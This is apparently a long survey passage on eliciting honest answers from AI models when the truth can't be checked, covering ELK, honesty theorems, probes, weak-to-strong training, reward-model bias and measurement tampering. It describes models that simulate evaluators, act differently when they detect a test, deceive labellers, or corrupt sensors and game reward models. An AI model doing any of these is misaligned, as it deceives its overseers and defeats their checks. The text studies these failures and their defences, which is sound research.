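In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues divide the AI system into a predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show, and a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The owner cannot check the answers when the system's plans are too complicated to follow, so the owner trains the reporter on simple plans, where people can see what happened, and hopes it will also answer correctly about complicated ones.

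Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and converts it into an answer like "inside the vault". An "evaluation simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right, so they have the same training error if every label is correct. If the labelers make any mistakes, the simulator has the lower error because it copies them.

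Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that this training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor must already contain an understanding of the situation. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and equal training errors don't guarantee that this one does.

### What makes an answer honest

Friedl and colleagues made the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, graphs that show what affects what, what a model observes and what it gets rewarded for. In the diagram for their weather example, no arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward, because nobody measured the sunshine.

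Let o be everything the model observes, and let P be the probabilities in the model's own picture of the world. The answer y to a question about Y is honest if:

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′

An honest answer is therefore the model's best guess, which may be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly repeat a mistaken call. The definition also ignores how sure the model is, so the answer is the same whether the model is 51% or 99% confident.

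Under Theorem 4.1, a model's honest answers are true if its observations leave only one possible value for the target and it performs close to optimally however the environment changes. Richens and Everitt had already shown that such a model must have a nearly accurate picture of its environment. It will therefore give the true value a probability above one half, which makes that value its best guess. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the circumstances and the answer itself doesn't change the facts.

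A model cannot be certain from weather reports whether the sun was shining, or from two conflicting accounts whether the bridge had fallen. The theorem covers neither case, and even a perfectly honest model would sometimes be wrong about both.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose the evaluator of the weather model reads only the temperature, while the model also receives rainfall and wind speed. Three in four warm days are dry.

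| Reported weather | Chance that the sun was shining | Honest answer | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and dry | 90% | Shining | Shining |
| Warm and wet | 30% | Not shining | Shining |
| Cold and dry | 40% | Not shining | Not shining |
| Cold and wet | 10% | Not shining | Not shining |

The evaluator's rule is sensible because the sun shone on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% of warm days. But on warm, wet days the evaluator rewards the less probable answer.

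If the training data include such days, the evaluator's mistakes are "learnable", meaning that the model's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the sunshine. By Theorem 5.1, every model that earns the maximum reward is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the evaluator misread one thermometer in ten at random, an honest model would still earn more on warm, dry days than a model that gave the opposite answer.

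Theorem 5.2 applies if the training data leave out warm, wet days. The evaluator then makes no mistakes during training, so the honest model and the simulator both earn the full reward. A training method that does not favour one equally rewarded model over another may produce either one. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues define one reward for giving the most probable answer and another for matching the evaluator, and show that the same behaviour maximises both during training. The theorem shows that this risk exists but not how large it is.

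Both theorems assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has one clear meaning. Theorem 5.1 also requires the technical conditions of Theorem 4.1. It applies only to models that have learned to earn the maximum reward, and real training often stops well short of that.

### Honesty does not choose the cues

In the vault, the system may know that the diamond is gone, so an honest report would solve the owner's problem. In the flood case, the model has only the two accounts and its general knowledge, so its honest answer, like a historian's verdict, is an inference from cues. If the model and the historian have read the same accounts, they can differ only in their background knowledge and in how they weigh the cues. A model that simulates historians might favour the confident witness because historians do, while an honest model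 might favour the witness with the better record, so choosing between the two models means choosing between those cues.

A model can meet the definition of honesty and still rely on bad cues. Friedl and colleagues describe a second referee, who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and ignores their accurate reports. This referee's calls are still honest. A model would be just as honest if it believed that confident witnesses are usually right and answered accordingly. Language models learn much of their picture of the world from what people write, so an honest model may share the historians' mistake.

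Honesty in this sense can conflict with the moral view, because its definition uses everything the model observes and so includes the rule of total evidence. Suppose a model gives a 52% probability that the bridge had fallen if it takes a witness's social group into account, and 48% if it does not. Its honest answer is that the bridge had fallen, but under the moral view, the model may not use the witness's group to reach it. The model could meet both requirements by explaining that it has set the group aside and giving its best guess from the remaining evidence.

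### Looking for truth without labels

If a judge's labels teach a model to copy the judge, developers might try to do without them. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's internal activity. For each claim, it feeds the model one version that calls the claim true and another that calls it false. A simple classifier, or probe, reads the activity and gives each version a probability of being correct, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises:

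(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. A probe that detects truth perfectly therefore has zero error, but so does one that detects whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim, because agreement also reverses when the claim is reversed. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2023.

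Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to answer this objection with a method called internal coherence maximization. The method searches for the set of labels D with the highest score:

U(D) = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label, given all the other labelled examples. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and repairs contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true. Developers then train the model on the resulting labels.

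The table gives the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 models after this training. For mathematics and common misconceptions, the supplied labels were correct answers. For choosing between two chatbot replies, each supplied label was one person's opinion, and the test labels were the majority opinion of four people.

| Task | Labels found by the model | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
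| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. A model that simulated those judges could not have done so well, so a method that uses no labels can be more accurate than the available judges.

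Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected to defeat the method. They imagined a developer who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs in which the preferred poem always mentioned it. The instructions asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance. It can draw out a concept the model already connects with the question, but not a meaning that only the developer has in mind. A language model has a concept of truth, so this limitation need not matter for the bridge. But the model also has a concept of what a well-informed reader would believe, and labels based on that concept could be just as predictable and logically consistent.

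In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the data. They compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from labels on a much easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Their main tests used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

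| Data | Question put to the model | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems | Which solution is more correct? | A professor agrees with one, chosen at random | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Political statements from a fact-checking site | Is the statement factually correct? | Political leaning | All methods except one kind of ensemble followed leaning more than correctness |
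| Comments on news sites | Is the comment sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All methods except repeated prompting followed toxicity about as much or more |

Less noticeable features did less damage. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy on the mathematics problems by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Repeated prompting, the exception in the last row of the table, is similar to Wen and colleagues' method but takes less compute. The model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again. This method relies on the labels predicting each other, but on the fact-checking data its labels still followed political leaning. Mutual predictability therefore does not answer Farquhar and colleagues' objection in every case.

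Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They combined CCS with training on the easy labels, hoping the easy task would rule out irrelevant features. They also built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, weighted either by their agreement with one another or by their performance on the easy task. The ensemble that succeeded on the political statements used probes based on the main differences in the model's activity between the "true" and "false" versions of each claim. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the same ensemble did not help with the news comments. A developer without correct labels could not have known in which case it had worked.

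Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores, but every method scored them about as confidently as the mathematics. Repeated prompting ended up classifying all the liberal opinions as correct. The same overconfidence about the bridge would hide that the evidence leaves the question open.

These experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning in writing first, so stronger models may do better. But the tests were too generous in one respect, because the researchers decided which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true" by using the correct labels, which nobody would have for a target that is never observed.

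### What could tell the two models apart

More tests of the same kind will not distinguish an honest model from a simulator. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of this for models that can detect signs of a test. A finite set of tests identifies only a class of models that behave alike on those tests, and models in that class may behave differently elsewhere. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when it did not. Narrowing the class further requires information beyond a model's inputs and outputs.

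*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses and then checked how much a single stated probability revealed. For the best models, that one number gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the fully inferred belief. These models can evidently summarise the belief behind their behaviour, but their answers would also fit together if they were consistently simulating their evaluator.

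Developers can instead look inside the model, as with the probes, or observe the target in a few cases where the two models would disagree. In the weather example, one sunshine recorder running on warm, wet days would be enough, but no such instrument exists for the bridge.

Training could also be designed to favour the honest model. Rejecting models below some level of skill would not help, because a simulator can be just as skilled. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe 197 proposals for solving the problem, many of which add a penalty meant to be larger for simulators. One proposal would reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the visible evidence is the same. But a simulator could use that state to choose randomly among the answers a person would consider possible. Another would penalise answers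 that change abruptly after a tiny change in the predictor's state. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that should reverse the answer.

The center gave prizes to 32 proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already published, then described new counterexamples to them. The new counterexamples show that a penalty could fail, but not that it usually would. Many of the proposals also rely on the predictor having information that a person cannot see, and the model in the flood case has no such information.

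In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, and later tell it that the evaluator is perfect. Even a model that simulates its evaluator should then give its best guess at the truth, because a perfect evaluator would believe the truth.

In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was misled. The prompt disclosed s during training, and in the final test it described a strict evaluator with s equal to 0. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers in that test, compared with 47.9% when the training prompts did not disclose s. Three of the nine training runs did not improve.

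This is weaker support than it seems, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more than accepting it whenever s was below 1, so the model had practised with evaluators who rewarded the truth. When nobody can see the target, the developer cannot provide such an evaluator and must hope that the model can infer what one would reward.

Lie detectors also depend on someone who can check the answers they flag. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a detector to send suspicious answers to trusted reviewers during labelling. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. But a reviewer who knows no more about the bridge than anyone else cannot correct a suspicious answer about it. And a lie detector would not flag a model that sincerely relied on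 a bad cue.

### Learning from weaker judges and easier questions

Experiments with imperfect labels give more reason for hope than the theorems do. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model labels the data and a stronger one learns from the labels. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best achievable accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

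If a teacher scores 60% and its student could reach 80% with perfect labels, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model could recover a substantial part of the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which weak labels draw out features that the strong model has already learned.

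This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, because these students had not learned to reproduce every mistake in the labels, though with enough labels they may. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually destroyed the student's advantage. Harris and colleagues add that students correct scattered errors better than systematic ones, since a simple rule such as "agree with the user" can explain many labels. The historians' trust in confident witnesses is a systematic error of this kind.

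Recent methods have recovered almost the whole gap on some tasks. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a student from weak labels. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents recovered 97% after another five days. Their best method recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code, but made no significant difference when applied to Claude Sonnet 4. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains students only on the teacher's labels that it predicts are correct, and they did as well as students trained on true labels.

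Both methods depended on knowing some of the answers. The Claude agents received a score for each idea, which could be calculated only by comparing the student's answers with correct labels. *Trust Functions* needed a small set of correctly labelled examples to learn which labels to trust.

Developers can also train a model on easy questions, for which they have reliable answers, and then ask it hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested this on questions ranked by difficulty, using human standards such as school level. The research institute Ai2 reports good results for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in its summary of the work, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, and concludes that supervising models on hard questions may be easier than researchers had thought.

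Later results are less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

One study divided six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made a model worse at levels far from the one it was trained on. Human ratings of difficulty mostly had little relation to what was difficult for the language models, which may explain some of the disagreement with earlier work.

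Whether practice transfers also depends on the form of the problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that practice on easy problems usually helped with harder ones in the same form, but gave almost no benefit, or even did harm, when the same procedure appeared in another form. A two-stage training method improved transfer between forms. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that success on easily checked tasks may not carry over to open-ended research tasks that people cannot judge reliably.

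A hard question also differs from one about an unobserved target. The researchers knew the answers to the hard questions in these studies, and a capable enough model could work many of them out. But no model, however capable, can determine what happened to the bridge if the surviving evidence is consistent with both accounts. Training can at most teach a model how to weigh such evidence.

For that purpose, the useful easy cases are old disputes that a later discovery settled. Suppose excavations have shown which of two witnesses was right in each of a thousand disputes. In every dispute, one witness had been right about other matters 90% of the time and the other 80%, and the witnesses' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Developers give the model only the original accounts and the witnesses' records, and reward it for agreeing with the excavation. A model that follows the witness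 with the better record is rewarded 69% of the time. A model that predicts the verdict of historians who trust the more confident witness is rewarded only 50% of the time, so it would now do worse than an honest model.

Using this training for the bridge requires the stability view's assumption that the cues mean the same thing in disputes that nobody can settle. Theorem 5.2 also leaves a risk that a model able to recognise such disputes could give the historians' answer in them, and follow the witnesses' records only where an excavation might contradict it.

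## Whether a cue survives being selected for or imitated

Old disputes that an excavation has settled can show which cues have indicated the truth so far, but a cue can become unreliable once someone has a reason to look for it or fake it. Suppose 60% of accurate flood accounts and 10% of inaccurate ones contain a telling detail, such as a remark that the fallen planks were still dry. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the detail raises an even chance that an account is accurate to 86%. Then dealers in old documents learn that a model relies on such details, and forgeries containing them come to make up half of all inaccurate accounts. Honest witnesses write as they did before, so the detail still appears in 60% of accurate accounts, but it now appears in 55% of inaccurate ones. The ratio falls to about 1.1, and the detail raises an even chance to only 52%.

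Searching or training for cases that score well on a cue puts selection pressure on the cue. This pressure can ruin it even if nobody forges anything, as an example from arithmetic shows.

### A test that impostors pass

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors. One picks a smaller number a, called the base, raises it to the power n and divides by n. The number passes if the remainder is a:

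aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

With base 2, the prime 7 passes because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, but 9 fails because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9. Every prime passes for every base, and most composite numbers fail after a few tries. Carmichael numbers are composite but pass for every base. Each Carmichael number n is a product of different primes, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

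Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and 7 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes the Fermat test for every base coprime to it is prime 99.4% of the time. Now suppose someone who knows only this test searches that range for a prime with more than one digit that ends in 5. No prime above 5 ends in 5, so the search returns only 1,105 and 2,465, which are both Carmichael numbers. Selecting for any property that is rare among primes and common among composite numbers also makes the test less reliable, though to a lesser degree.

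The searcher has wrongly applied the 99.4% figure, which describes passing numbers in general, to numbers that a search picked out. Bayes' theorem still holds. Factoring the results would reveal this mistake, but nobody can count the false positives when the target can't be observed.

A stronger test exposes 561. If n is prime, only 1 and n − 1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by n. The Rabin–Miller test therefore starts with the exponent n − 1, halves it repeatedly and looks for any other square root of 1. With base 2:

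2⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1, 2²⁸⁰ ≡ 1, 2¹⁴⁰ ≡ 67 (mod 561)

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. Two of its factors can be found from 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, since 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

### A predictor that cannot tell

In the vault example, an honest report would reveal the tampering. Christiano uses the Fermat test to describe a worse case. Suppose an AI system predicts what cameras will show, and its overseers choose the actions it predicts will lead to pictures of smiling people. In ordinary cases the people in the pictures really are happy, just as numbers that pass the Fermat test are usually prime. But a search through many possible actions may find one that corrupts the cameras. If the predictor works like the Fermat test, it runs the same calculation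 in both cases, and nothing inside it distinguishes them.

Rewarding honesty would then be useless, because the system has no better answer to give, and reading its internal activity would not help either. Christiano finds this situation extremely strange. He accepts that some people would not call it a failure of alignment, since the system does not know what it is doing, but the cameras would be just as corrupted.

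ARC hoped to prove that a feasible calculation can always tell sufficiently distinct mechanisms apart. Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some precise version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He knew of no clear counterexample. Primes and Carmichael numbers come closest, but good tests can separate them. However, the claim covers every possible computation, and without an exact definition of "distinct mechanisms" it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Even if a good test exists, training might not find it, just as mathematicians had the Fermat test for centuries before they found stronger ones.

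Christiano considers remedies that do not need the general claim, so the other 80% is not the chance of disaster. Developers could use so many different sensors that tampering with all of them is harder than doing the task. He worries that powerful systems would still look for a way to tamper, and that only the defenders' greater physical strength would stop them. A more modest aim is to make the sensors good enough that nobody could corrupt them by accident. A planner that corrupted them would then have to do so deliberately, and might therefore contain the distinction that the predictor lacks. Developers could also try to define what it means for a system to know what is going on, and then monitor whether theirs does. He offers all of these as research directions, not working methods.

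### Asking whether the reason is the normal one

A cue can look the same while the reason for it changes. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to look for that change. Developers would first explain, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, why it predicts that a diamond will stay on camera in ordinary cases. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. Developers would need to know only that the normal reason is missing, not what the thief did.

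The plan requires a definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in large networks, and ARC had neither when it proposed this. In 2024, Christiano, Jacob Hilton and two colleagues made part of the problem precise by studying a game in which an attacker alters a function so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, and a defender must recognise that input when it appears. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, and for decision trees of moderate size. For general programs, however, they showed, using a cryptographic construction, that an attacker can hide the change from every efficient defender. This counts against a fully general method, though ordinary training may never produce anything so well hidden.

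David Johnston and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI reported in 2025 that detectors based on a model's internal activity worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks they tried.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for this problem. One consists of short programs in which a robber may remove a "diamond" object from a list. Three measurements check the list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone, but a hard rock satisfies one check and altered code satisfies the other two. A detector has to distinguish these programs from those in which the diamond is safe. It may learn from simple cases without tampering and from the measurements in harder cases, but never from the true answers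 to those harder cases.

The most successful method on most of the datasets used failed tampering as a clue. If two measurements show a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to tell such cases from simple ones, hoping it would also recognise tampering that fooled all three measurements. It often beat simple methods but usually did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On the dataset closest to everyday programming, which asks whether code that passes its tests is correct, no method closed much of that gap. The researchers also put the tampering in by hand, and a system under pressure to get past the detector might learn to leave no failed attempts.

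### Rewarding a cause and rewarding a symptom

People also adapt to cues. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this will contribute more. The company gets better applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute, it gets the same applicants with longer lists of contributions. The data may show the same correlation between contributing and skill in both cases.

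Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a decision rule as the average value of the target after people adapt to the rule, minus its average value before. If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. People can improve the target only by changing one of its causes, but Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a symptom can also produce improvement if the easiest way to get the symptom includes working on a cause.

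Suppose practice raises skill one for one, and skill shows in an applicant's portfolio. The company scores applicants by portfolio alone. Let p be how much an applicant increases practice and q how much the portfolio improves. Each applicant maximises q minus the cost of the effort, which could take any of these forms:

| Cost of the effort | Change in practice | Change in portfolio | Change in skill |
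|---|---|---|---|
| p² − pq + q²/2 (doing both saves effort) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| p² + q²/4 (the costs are separate) | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| p² + pq + q²/2 (doing both costs extra) | −1 | +2 | −1 |

In the last row, polishing the portfolio takes time away from practice, and applicants get worse. The company sees the same improvement in portfolios in every row. To tell the rows apart without observing skill, it needs to know both what causes skill and how hard each kind of effort is for applicants. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure.

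A rule based on causes can become more accurate when people respond to it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, discuss a bank that wants to know who will repay a loan. In their example, everyone with an income above 40 repays, nobody with an income below 20 does, and between those incomes repayment depends on a circumstance the bank cannot see. The bank lends only to people with an income of at least 40. If everyone between 20 and 40 can and does raise their income to 40, they all repay and the bank makes no mistakes. If the bank instead lent on the basis of a qualification that has no effect on repayment, it would attract people who get the qualification and then default.

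This result holds only if enough of the cause makes the outcome certain and people are able to acquire that much. Otherwise, Góis and colleagues find the same trade-off as in the skin cancer example, except that here people's adaptation causes the shift. Their experiments used artificial data. Gaming a rule may also be easier than improving. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier result that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is easier than every way of gaming, but argues that a well-designed rule can avoid this limit in the long run.

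### Reward models under pressure

Developers of language models routinely put cues under selection pressure. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people chose longer answers more often, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model will then learn to be wordy.

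In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, penalised length instead, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Beginning a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise get right, the model scored agreement with the user higher between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing one direction from the model's internal activity reduced the length and uncertainty biases. This did not work for the bias towards agreeing with users, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

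Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to make reward models respond only to what makes an answer good. They had a language model rewrite answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also attached pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labelled them as ties, so that the reward model would not learn to reward style alone. The method doesn't require a list of misleading features in advance, but it does rely on the language model to identify what makes an answer good. On a standard benchmark, a reward model built on Google's Gemma-2-9B reached 87.8% accuracy with this method, against 81.2% with ordinary training.

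Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, gave more weight to some of the human choices and less to others. This raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style points to the wrong answer, but lowered it on a set of safety questions.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into two parts. One part determines the reward, and training discourages the other from containing anything that predicts it. The researchers planted a false cue by adding the same eager opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When they tested their model on data where the phrase appeared equally often in both, it was 1.7 points less accurate than one trained without the phrase. A standard reward model lost 11.4 points. The planted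 phrase had no part in the original human choices, but flattery that sways people is a cause of the label, as confident wording was for the overseer, so the method would not be expected to remove it.

The same experiments show that testing a reward model on fixed answers reveals little about how well it works once a language model is trained to maximize its scores. The table compares four reward models on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Before this training, the language model solved 53.3% of them.

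| Reward model | Accuracy in choosing between fixed answers | Problems solved after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.2% | 50.1% |
| GoalRM, an earlier method | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| InfoRM, another earlier method | 58.0% | 24.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 58.4% | 56.1% |

The judge that was most accurate on a fixed set of answers made the language model worse. Two reward models whose accuracy differed by less than half a point led to results 31 points apart.

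When training stops rewarding one misleading cue, it can also push the model toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that fell as answers got longer. Average length dropped from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the length penalty had no such effect. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

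Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from a shift of this kind, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model, with the same score on those answers, can help one language model and harm another. None of the 30 published fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift. They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with true quality. When nobody observes the target, developers can measure the first three but not true quality. They could see that a model had become more confident about old floods, but not whether it had become less accurate.

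### Imitated signs of sentience

Scientists cannot observe whether another creature can feel pain, so they infer it from behaviour. Hermit crabs, for example, are less likely to leave a shell after an electric shock if it is a kind they prefer, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the shell's value rather than simply reacting by reflex. In 2021, the philosopher Jonathan Birch led a review for the British government that used several such markers, and the government then extended its animal sentience law to crabs, lobsters and octopuses.

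Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews argued in a 2023 essay that this reasoning fails for language models. People have written at length about pain, fear and pleasure, and about the behaviour that convinces them others feel these things. A system trained to continue human text will reproduce that behaviour whether or not it feels anything. Further training can add to the problem if users prefer a companion who seems to care. Birch calls this the gaming problem, although the system need not intend to deceive anyone. The behaviour becomes about equally probable with and without sentience, so its likelihood ratio is close to one and it provides little evidence either way.

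In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, including Birch, gave language models a version of the crab's choice, in a game where the options that earned the most points came with a stated amount of pain. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, gave up points once the stated pain was severe enough. Unlike the crab, the models were trained on many descriptions of people making this kind of choice.

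Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed removing what an AI system could imitate, by questioning it about consciousness only if it has had no access to what people say about the subject. This would restore the value of its answers as evidence, but almost all human writing refers to feelings, and a model trained without those references might not understand the questions. Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested in 2023 that developers could train models on questions about their own internal states whose answers researchers can check, and then ask them about feelings. This assumes that a model trained to be accurate on the checkable questions would also be accurate about feelings, where nobody can check the answer.

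Birch suggests looking beneath behaviour for deep computational features that sentient animals share and that a system could not pick up just by copying text. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues used scientific theories of consciousness to list such features, including a central workspace that makes information available to the whole system. The theories disagree, and some deny that any computation is enough for consciousness. Developers could also build in these features deliberately, which would help to make the system conscious if the theory behind them is correct but would otherwise only add another symptom.

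## Which cues current models rely on when the answer cannot be checked

Changing one cue at a time shows which cues a model follows, even when nobody knows the truth. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) applies this method to disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. The researchers gave a model one web page passage arguing for "yes" and another arguing for "no", and counted how often its answer agreed with each. Adding a line stating which question a passage addressed made the model considerably more likely to agree with it. Adding scientific references or a neutral tone made little difference or made agreement less likely. When models rated the passages from 1 to 5, the ratings hardly predicted which ones their answers agreed with.

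These passages came without web addresses or dates, so the models had little information about who wrote them. Later experiments supplied more information about sources, and models respond to it, but very unevenly.

### Recognizing a cue and using it

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on their 500 scenarios of conflicting reports. In a typical scenario, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10:00, later reports give its location at noon, and the model must choose which of two locations the evidence better supports for 14:00.

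In one test, two sources disagree. One was right in 7 of 8 earlier cases and the other in 4 of 8. The experimenters swap these records and measure the effect on the model's answers. An effect of 100 points means the model always sides with the source that has the better record, and 0 means the swap changes nothing overall. In a separate conversation, they ask the model which source has the better record.

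Three other tests work the same way. The independence test compares two reports from separate observations with two that pass on a single observation. The event-time test compares reports about noon, after the trusted record, with reports about 08:00, before it. The text-order test changes only which information comes first on the page. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, with effects in percentage points.

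| Model | Recognizes the better record | Swapping records | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
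| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B recognize which source has the better record almost equally well, but GPT-6 Sol bases every choice on the record and Qwen3.8-27B bases none on it. Asking a model which source is more reliable therefore reveals little about whether it will trust that source. A model can also recognize the better record without knowing both records accurately. In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B almost always identified the better of two unequal records but recalled both scores correctly only 54.5% of the time. When two records were equally good, it never said so.

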